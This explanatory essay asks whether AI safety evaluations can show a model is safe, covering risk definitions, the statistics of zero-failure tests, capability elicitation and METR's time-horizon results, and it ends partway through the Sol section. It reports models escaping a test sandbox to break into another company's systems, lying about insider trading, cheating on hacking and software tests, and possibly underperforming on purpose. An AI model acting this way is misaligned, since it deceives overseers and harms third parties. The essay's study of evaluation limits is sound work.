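# Can measurement establish that an AI system is safe, and why do some measurement bodies decline to issue verdicts?

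## What would it take to establish that an AI system is safe?

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system that yields a score or a set of observations. Developers (here, the companies that train the most capable AI models) run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Developers publish their results in safety reports, press releases and system cards (technical documents that accompany a new model). Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that developers offer these results as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. The strength of that evidence depends on what "safe" means and on how much a reader must assume to draw that conclusion from a test result.

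### Evaluations and who runs them

The word "evaluation" covers several activities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, uses it for structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, uses it more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, abilities, weaknesses or possible effects, before or after release.

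Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four methods in an early statement of its approach. The simplest is a set of questions marked automatically. The institute found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, domain experts search a model for harmful abilities and for ways around its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop harmful use or behaviour. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a job with many steps to complete with little human help. The output may therefore be a percentage, a list of successful attacks or a difference between two groups of people, none of which is a quantity of harm.

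Developers have the model first and normally decide whether to release it. Outside testers mostly depend on them for early access. The British institute opened in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. The United States has a counterpart, and CEPA, a think tank, also lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China. METR, one of the independent groups, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Here, "measurement body" means any organisation, public or private, that tests AI systems or reviews such tests and reports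 what it finds.

### What "safe" means

The engineering definition of safety predates chatbot testing. *Safety aspects* (2014), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A kettle can therefore meet the definition even if it occasionally scalds someone. ISO and IEC say that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise writers of standards to avoid the word where possible, for example by writing "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

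Under this definition, nobody can call a system safe without saying what it is for. ISO and IEC count both the intended use and any misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. A model that is acceptable as a coding assistant on monitored servers may not be acceptable as a free download, because nobody can watch what people do with it. The definition also depends on how much risk people accept, which is not a property of the system. Bengio and colleagues leave acceptance out and define an AI system's safety as being unlikely to cause harm, but someone still has to decide how unlikely harm must be.

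### Five steps from a score to a release

Take an invented case. A developer has built a coding assistant and wants to offer it to the public. A measurement body gives the underlying model 50 hacking tasks of the capture-the-flag kind, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a piece of text, the flag, somewhere inside. The model finds 3 flags. Five statements, each of a different kind, lead from that result to a release:

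1. A score: the model solved 3 of 50 hacking tasks.
2. A claim about the model: it cannot break into a defended company network on its own.
3. An estimate of harm in use: the assistant would add about 20 successful cyberattacks a year.
4. A judgement: that much extra harm is acceptable for a public coding assistant.
5. A decision: release it.

Risk managers divide the work in much the same way, and each step requires more than the result of the previous one. ISO and IEC separate risk analysis, which estimates a risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats the deployment decision as a further step. Under the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers first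 evaluate the model, then model and estimate each risk, then determine whether the risk is acceptable, and finally decide whether to proceed.

Even the score depends on the 3 successes and 47 failures being real. If a task's server is broken, the attempt counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task. A model may also succeed because it saw the answers in training or obtained them some other way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS.

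The claim about the model needs two premises: that the test brought out what the model can do, and that the 50 tasks are a fair sample of the skill in question. Testers call the work of bringing out a model's abilities elicitation. It includes prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget, and it can change the result considerably. The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can lead people to underestimate a model, as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). With ten times the budget, the invented model might find 3 flags again, or it might find 15. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge a model's overall hacking ability. Chance also affects the score. A model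 that could solve 15 per cent of such tasks in the long run would still solve 3 or fewer out of 50 about one time in twenty. Kaur argues that the rate testers observe is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the supposed attacker and the choice of test cases, and changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

Estimating harm requires a risk model, which describes who would use the system to do damage, how, how often, and what would stand in their way. Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups of modest skill would use the assistant, that each makes 10 attempts a year on small firms, and that 1 per cent of attempts succeed today. Suppose also that the assistant raises this to 1.2 per cent and that a successful attack costs the victim $50,000. Then 100 successful attacks a year become 120, and the extra damage is $1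 million. Of these inputs, only the rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent has any connection with the test, and somebody had to guess it from 3 flags out of 50. A guess of 2 per cent would give 100 extra successful attacks and $5 million in extra damage. A model that cannot carry out an attack alone can still add to the damage, because criminals can use it for the parts it does well, such as writing a convincing email or a piece of code, and do the rest themselves.

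*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this step with real scores. It ranks the tasks in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag problems, by how long the first human team took to solve each one. It credits a leading model with 20 of 42 tasks, about 48 per cent, and assumes that the model can solve the easiest 48 per cent. It then uses the hardest task in that group to represent the model's ability when calculating harm. The paper counts five tasks for which it had no result as failures. This makes the model look weaker, which is the less cautious choice for a risk estimate, although the paper calls it conservative. The paper also makes a substantial assumption in treating the model's successes as if they followed the human ordering. Its own breakdown shows success rates of 99 per cent on easy tasks, 50 per cent on medium ones and 14 per cent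 on hard ones, so the model solved some hard tasks while failing half of the medium ones.

Biology gives an example of how poorly a test result can predict harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work, because they still needed materials and manual skill. A state laboratory already has both, so the same model could matter more there. *Early lessons*, from the British institute, makes the general point that without detailed risk modelling, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".

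Safeguards affect this estimate too. Testers who switch them off learn what the model can do without them, but most users will use the model with safeguards on. If testers leave them on, the result also depends on how well they work. In tests that the AI Safety Institute described in 2024, users broke the safeguards immediately with basic prompts.

The judgement needs a standard of acceptability, which testing cannot produce. ISO and IEC say that people can set the tolerable level by the values of society, by a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, by the demands on the product, and by factors such as cost. In the invented case, 20 extra attacks might seem acceptable for a tool that helps thousands of programmers, some of whom will use it to fix the flaws that attackers exploit. The owners of the 20 firms may disagree. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation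 a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits, usually as levels of capability. A developer who does this makes the judgement directly from a claim about the model and leaves the estimate of harm implicit in the choice of limit.

Before releasing the assistant, the developer also has to judge whether it could help someone make a weapon or mislead the people who rely on it, and the hacking result has no bearing on either question. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. The developer also has to choose how to release the assistant, for instance gradually, only to approved users, or to everyone. If the risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards and estimate the risk again. Some developers write up their reasoning and evidence as a safety case. By the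 time developers decide on release, many of the most advanced systems are already in use inside the company, and much less is known about how developers decide on internal use.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The hacking test measures a capability, which is what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the two terms in nearly the same words. Testers measure a capability by telling the model to succeed and giving it all the help they can. They measure a propensity by putting the model in a tempting situation and leaving it alone.

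Apollo Research, a partner of the British institute, built a situation of this kind for a summit in 2023. A language model managed a share portfolio for a fictional company. It was told that insider trading is illegal, then received messages about the company's poor results and an insider tip. The AI Safety Institute reports that the model acted on the tip 70 per cent of the time and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. Nobody doubted that the model could buy shares, so the 70 per cent measures its propensity to trade on the tip. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people build on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

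Whether a model's capabilities or its inclinations matter more depends on the argument for safety. If a model cannot do a certain kind of damage even with help, its inclinations hardly matter for that risk. Once it can, the developer has to argue from what the model tends to do or from the safeguards around it. CSIS notes that dangerous capabilities and dangerous inclinations can occur separately, since an obedient model may help a criminal and a disobedient one may be too weak to hurt anyone. The Hugging Face incident involved both dangers.

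### Risk conclusions and verdicts

A risk conclusion is a statement of how likely or how large a harm is, such as "about 20 extra attacks a year" or "the risk is low". A verdict is a statement that the risk is acceptable, or that the system may be deployed. The word "low" blurs the difference, because people seldom call a risk low unless they find it acceptable. To reject the figure of 20 attacks, an opponent has to find fault with the test or the risk model, but someone who expects to be among the victims can accept every number and still reject the verdict. A measurement body can therefore publish risk conclusions without giving verdicts. The AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe".

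How far can measurement support the score, the claim about the model and the estimate of harm? And should the developer, a regulator or a measurement body judge whether the harm is acceptable and decide on release?

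## How much does a test with no failures prove?

The best result a safety test can give is no failures, as when testers send a model several hundred harmful requests and it refuses them all. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts will often refuse a few hundred requests in a row. A test with no failures is therefore consistent with a range of failure rates, from zero up to a limit that can be worked out in a line or two of algebra.

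### The rule of three

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, independently of its other answers, the chance that it passes n prompts in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and by convention statisticians rule out any p that would make passing every prompt less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or, taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so this upper limit is about 3/n.

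Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it when they read reports in which more than 30 patients had operations and none had complications.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that developers and researchers often use, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.577 per cent on its harm rate, and the exact formula gives 0.574 per cent. At a million uses a day, a model at that limit would give more than 5,700 harmful answers daily. The true rate may be zero, but 520 refusals cannot rule out a rate this high. The daily figure also assumes that all million requests resemble those in AdvBench. If only one in 1,000 is a harmful request, and the model handles the rest harmlessly,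 the limit falls to about six harmful answers a day.

Doubling the number of prompts without a failure only halves the limit, so testers would need about 3 million such prompts to bring it down to one in a million. A single failure among the 520 prompts would raise the limit from 0.57 to about 0.91 per cent.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

The 95 per cent describes how often the method goes wrong. It is not the probability that this particular model is below the limit, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. The Bayesian form of the argument makes that belief explicit. It starts with the odds that the model has some unacceptable harm rate, p1, as opposed to an acceptable one, p0. The test result then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under the first hypothesis than under the second.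 For n clean prompts the ratio is

[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

Kaur applies this formula to AI safety tests, mostly with p0 at half of p1, because halving the harm rate is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, each clean prompt multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by about 0.995. Those odds halve after 138 clean prompts and fall to a tenth of their starting value after 458. Someone who starts at even odds should think the higher rate about 7 per cent likely after 520 clean prompts. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same 520 prompts multiply the odds by 0.77, so that person should still think the higher rate 44 per cent likely.

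| Unacceptable rate (acceptable rate is half) | Chance that a model at this rate passes 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut them tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

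Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor, but these numbers follow from the formula and anyone can check them. The choice of p0 is more open to argument, though it makes little difference to the conclusion about rare harms. If the acceptable model is one that never fails, 69 clean prompts halve the odds that the tested model has a 1 per cent failure rate. But even with this most favourable comparison, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of a 0.1 per cent failure rate only to 0.59 times their starting value.

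Kaur sets the required shift in the odds by comparing how bad the possible mistakes would be. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should want the odds of elevated risk to fall to 1 in 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a 1 per cent rate, 9,204 at 0.1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent. The required number of prompts therefore depends partly on the factor of 100, a value judgement that no test can measure.

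The starting odds are also hard to choose. There are several neutral priors, meaning ones that favour no particular rate, and they give different answers. After 520 clean prompts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average harm rate of 0.19 per cent, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.10 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever real information is available instead, and warns that the 95 per cent limit, though it looks cautious, can lead to bad decisions. If an old model has been tested on 5,000 prompts and a new one on 500, both without a failure, the new model's upper limit is ten times as high. A developer comparing these limits might keep the old model in service despite good engineering reasons to think the new one safer.

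### When one failure counts for more

If one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, that failure multiplies the odds of elevated risk by p1/p0, which is 2 in these examples, and the 519 clean prompts then lower them. At rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the combined effect is to multiply the odds by 1.54. One failure is therefore stronger evidence than none, because it raises the odds by about half, whereas a test with no failures would have lowered them by less than a quarter. The gap widens for rarer harms, where a test with no failures barely changes the odds but a single failure still nearly doubles them.

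For more common harms, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. Kaur puts the crossing point for 520 prompts at a harm rate of about 0.13 per cent. At 1 per cent, a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one, on a logarithmic scale. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure is also evidence of safety. A model with a 1 per cent rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate two or three times. A single failure is therefore more likely to come from the safer model, and it cuts the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold, while a test with no failures cuts them fourteenfold. A single failure is evidence of elevated risk only for harm rates below about 0.27 per cent, so a test with no failures outweighs opposing evidence from a single failure only between 0.13 and 0.27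 per cent.

All this concerns how often a model fails. One reproduced failure is much stronger evidence about whether the model can produce a certain output at all than any number of clean prompts. If testers have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly recording that output, Kaur's formula implies that one recorded instance is 20 times as probable if the model can produce it as if it cannot. Clean prompts barely change the odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely will look, in almost any test, like one that cannot produce it. Some harms are unacceptable even once, and for those the important question is whether the model can cause them at all.

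### A sharper test beats a longer one

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to get evidence. Testers can also widen the gap between the two rates in the formula: q1, the chance that a test procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Suppose a skilled team of attackers would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the odds of elevated risk fall ninefold. With fixed prompts that elicit harm 0.1 per cent of the time from unsafe models and 0.05 per cent of the time from acceptable ones, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

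A high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a team's failure informative. Five failures by a team that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones would provide slightly less evidence than one failure by the first team. If a team breaks 90 per cent of both, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a published procedure. They show why readers need to know how often a team breaks acceptable models, in addition to the attack success rate that red-teaming reports usually give.

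To measure q1, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, so they can see how often their procedure detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a measured rate would be too high if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently from the reference. q0 is even harder to estimate, because testers must first find a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

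The gain from skilled attackers is also easy to exaggerate. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has completed only one trial. A second trial requires a different operator who starts again with no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks this kind of miscounting is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour. The warning is candid, since Kaur works at a firm that may gain if developers trust fixed benchmarks less.

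### What existing test suites can support

Kaur's audit of eight public test suites is narrow. It compares only the number of prompts in each suite with these requirements, and it assumes the same harm rates for all of them. Two of the suites don't count harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

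A test with no failures is good evidence against common harms. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 per cent, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a model that fails that often, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A developer has the resources to run a test of this size many times, and a clean result gives good reason to believe that the model fails on fewer than one in a hundred such requests. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1 per cent, the test needs 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100. StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, would find no failures 73 per cent of the time in a model with that rate.

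Showing that a new model is safer than the old one is harder than bounding a single model's failure rate. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that fall ranges from 15 to 59 per cent, so a developer who runs one of them on both models and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether the new one is safer.

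Kaur thinks people should stop seeking larger benchmarks for the rarest harms. Assuming budgets limit testing to 100,000 independent prompts, even a test with no failures could not halve the odds of elevated risk if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A cheap way to produce varied and realistic test cases would lower that threshold. Kaur does not claim that the rate for help with biological or nuclear weapons falls below it, since nobody has good estimates of those rates.

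### Independent trials and representative inputs

Every calculation so far depends on the prompts being independent. Test writers often produce prompts in families, each made up of a template and its paraphrases, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose that the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises to about 1.1 per cent. If the model always treats a whole family alike, there are only 52 independent trials and the limit is above 5 per cent. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a result with no failures more likely.

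Readers can seldom make the correction from published results. Kaur looked at nine documents from developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer worse than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report does not give enough information to calculate what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual answers.

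The second assumption is that the prompts represent the requests the model will receive in use. Without it, the limit does not hold. If all of a model's dangerous behaviour occurs on a kind of request that the test leaves out, a million prompts without a failure provide no information about that behaviour. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is not very surprising, since most users are not trying to misuse the model. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

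### Older lessons from aircraft software

Engineers were dealing with rare failures long before AI safety testing began. By the early 1990s, critical systems on passenger aircraft were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a system installed on 1,000 aircraft for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet.

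Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), asked how long it would take to test for this level of reliability. Their example was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and that single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

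They allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in service but that testers can run fast. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception did not cover it. A language model is closer to the exception, because testers can run many copies at once. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the means of judging whether an answer was right. In a chatbot test, a grader that misses half of the harmful answers doubles the true upper limit on their rate, and running more prompts through the same grader will not reveal the error.

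Littlewood and Strigini also argued in their 1993 paper that an observer with no prior knowledge, who has watched a program run for t hours without a failure, should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. By the same reasoning, a model that has passed 520 prompts has an even chance of passing the next 520 and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through a million. To expect more, the observer needs confidence that comes from something other than the test. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must already believe in roughly that figure before testing begins.

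In other branches of engineering, such confidence can come from a generous safety margin or from making only small changes to a trusted design. Littlewood and Strigini thought that software offered much less of either, because it has no clear equivalent of mechanical stress and nobody can say how similar two programs are. A good track record also gives limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last ten models caused no disaster could therefore claim an 11/12 chance that the next one won't either. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, and it assumes that the new model is like the old ones.

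Fixing faults does not solve the problem either. In one command and control system, testers corrected each fault as it appeared. As total testing rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units, so nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than four times the reliability. The frequent faults show up first, and the rare ones remain. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, which only another long run without failure can rule out.

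Another way to calculate a very low failure rate is to combine several protections and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of an output filter also assumes independence, but an attacker who hides a request in code may get past both. Testing that assumption directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

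The level of reliability that testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence available and how much confidence people want. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when they objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit for all tests.

### Miles without a crash

Self-driving cars show that a test with no failures must be much longer for rare harms than for common ones. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, they would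 have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than the American rate.

The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to 275 million miles, though it is still far from 8.8 billion. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter. The evidence on common harms is now good. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, compared 50 million of Waymo's miles with human driving in the same cities and found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers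 first had to make large adjustments, because robotaxi companies must report minor crashes that human drivers often leave unreported. The gap is large enough that Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes even if those adjustments were off by a good deal.

Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths whoever is to blame. Even if this was the only death, the upper limit for 271.3 million miles is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million, well above the human figure. Waymo would need about 435 million miles in total, with no further death, to get below that figure. Its cars have been driving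 on public roads all this time, so somebody had to accept the risk of fatal crashes before there were enough miles to measure it.

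## What do high and low scores show about what a model can do?

The result of a dangerous-capability test depends on the testers' skill, because they have to help the model do its best. If a model breaks into a practice network without cheating, it can do so under the conditions of the test. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Testers therefore treat a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

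### Why a failure is weak evidence

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an early statement of this asymmetry. Its main example concerns buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In the first published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws it was given. A project called Naptime then put the same model, without retraining it, in a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. The model now exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts.

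As with teams of attackers, a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the procedure usually finds that ability in models that have it. Testers seldom know how often it does. Before Naptime, for example, nobody could have known how much of GPT-4 Turbo's ability the first test had missed.

How good elicitation has to be depends on whom the testers are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse by people, testers only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and don't need to find everything it could ever do. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without refusal training or the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state. If somebody steals or publishes the model itself, attackers have much the same advantages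 as the testers.

The argument fails for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found or do badly on the test on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that more thorough testing with current methods cannot establish what a model is unable to do. Later measurements support most of this, but they also give testers a partial way to look for the upper limit of a model's abilities.

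### What moves a score

The amount of computing a model is allowed can change its score as much as its tools do. Models read and write text in short chunks called tokens, and testers usually stop an attempt after a fixed number of them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this limit in *More compute, more capability*. Models solved about 8 per cent of its short hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

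A low token limit understates a model's ability most on long tasks. For each of 289 tasks, AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, and found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these count as failures. Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so the same limit understates their ability more than it did that of older models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues examined the same problem with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, because many evaluations still report results at a single restrictive budget.

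AISI's remedy is to report a curve of scores against token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound. If it has flattened, more tokens alone will probably not raise the score. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model that AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. In a research note, METR (2026) points out that a plain score is good enough when a larger budget hardly changes it. A flat curve is evidence of a ceiling, which partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, but only for one model with one set of tools. GPT-4 Turbo's curve could have been flat at 5 per cent in its original scaffold without indicating what the model could do with Naptime.

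Scores also depend on the scoring rules. The rise from 71 to 100 per cent came from allowing several attempts. That rule is appropriate when an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, but not when the attacker gets only one chance. In METR's work on software tasks, success fell substantially when graders assessed the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

A score can also be too high if the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined in AISI's own hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. The models often did not admit this when asked. AISI reads the transcripts of the tests it publishes and believes that cheating has not inflated those results, though it acknowledges limits to that assurance. Treating a score as a lower bound on what a model can do depends on such checks.

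### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, shows how far a single scoring rule can move a result. METR reports ability as a time horizon, a measure that it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people first do a set of tasks, and the time they take stands for the difficulty of each task. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve has the form

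P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of eight hours and β equal to 1, a model would have an 80 per cent chance on a two-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a task of 32 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

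The suite that METR (2026) used for Sol has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR makes six attempts at each task, and people review any attempt that looks like cheating. By METR's account, Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. Sol exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow, and in some cases it obtained information about the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

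| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard rule treats a model that cheated on a task as unable to have done it honestly. That will sometimes be wrong, so its figure of 11.3 hours is the closest to a lower bound. The most generous rule credits Sol with work it did not do, although finding a way around a test also takes some skill.

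Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents routinely overstepping their limits when they faced hard tasks. The discarded attempts therefore probably include many that would have failed, so leaving them out pushes the estimate up. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which have the most influence on the upper part of the curve. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

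METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It had already warned that the suite was unreliable above 16 hours. Two of the three estimates are well above 16 hours, and the interval around the third includes it.

### Does METR's conclusion about Sol follow?

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add protections or restrict a model.

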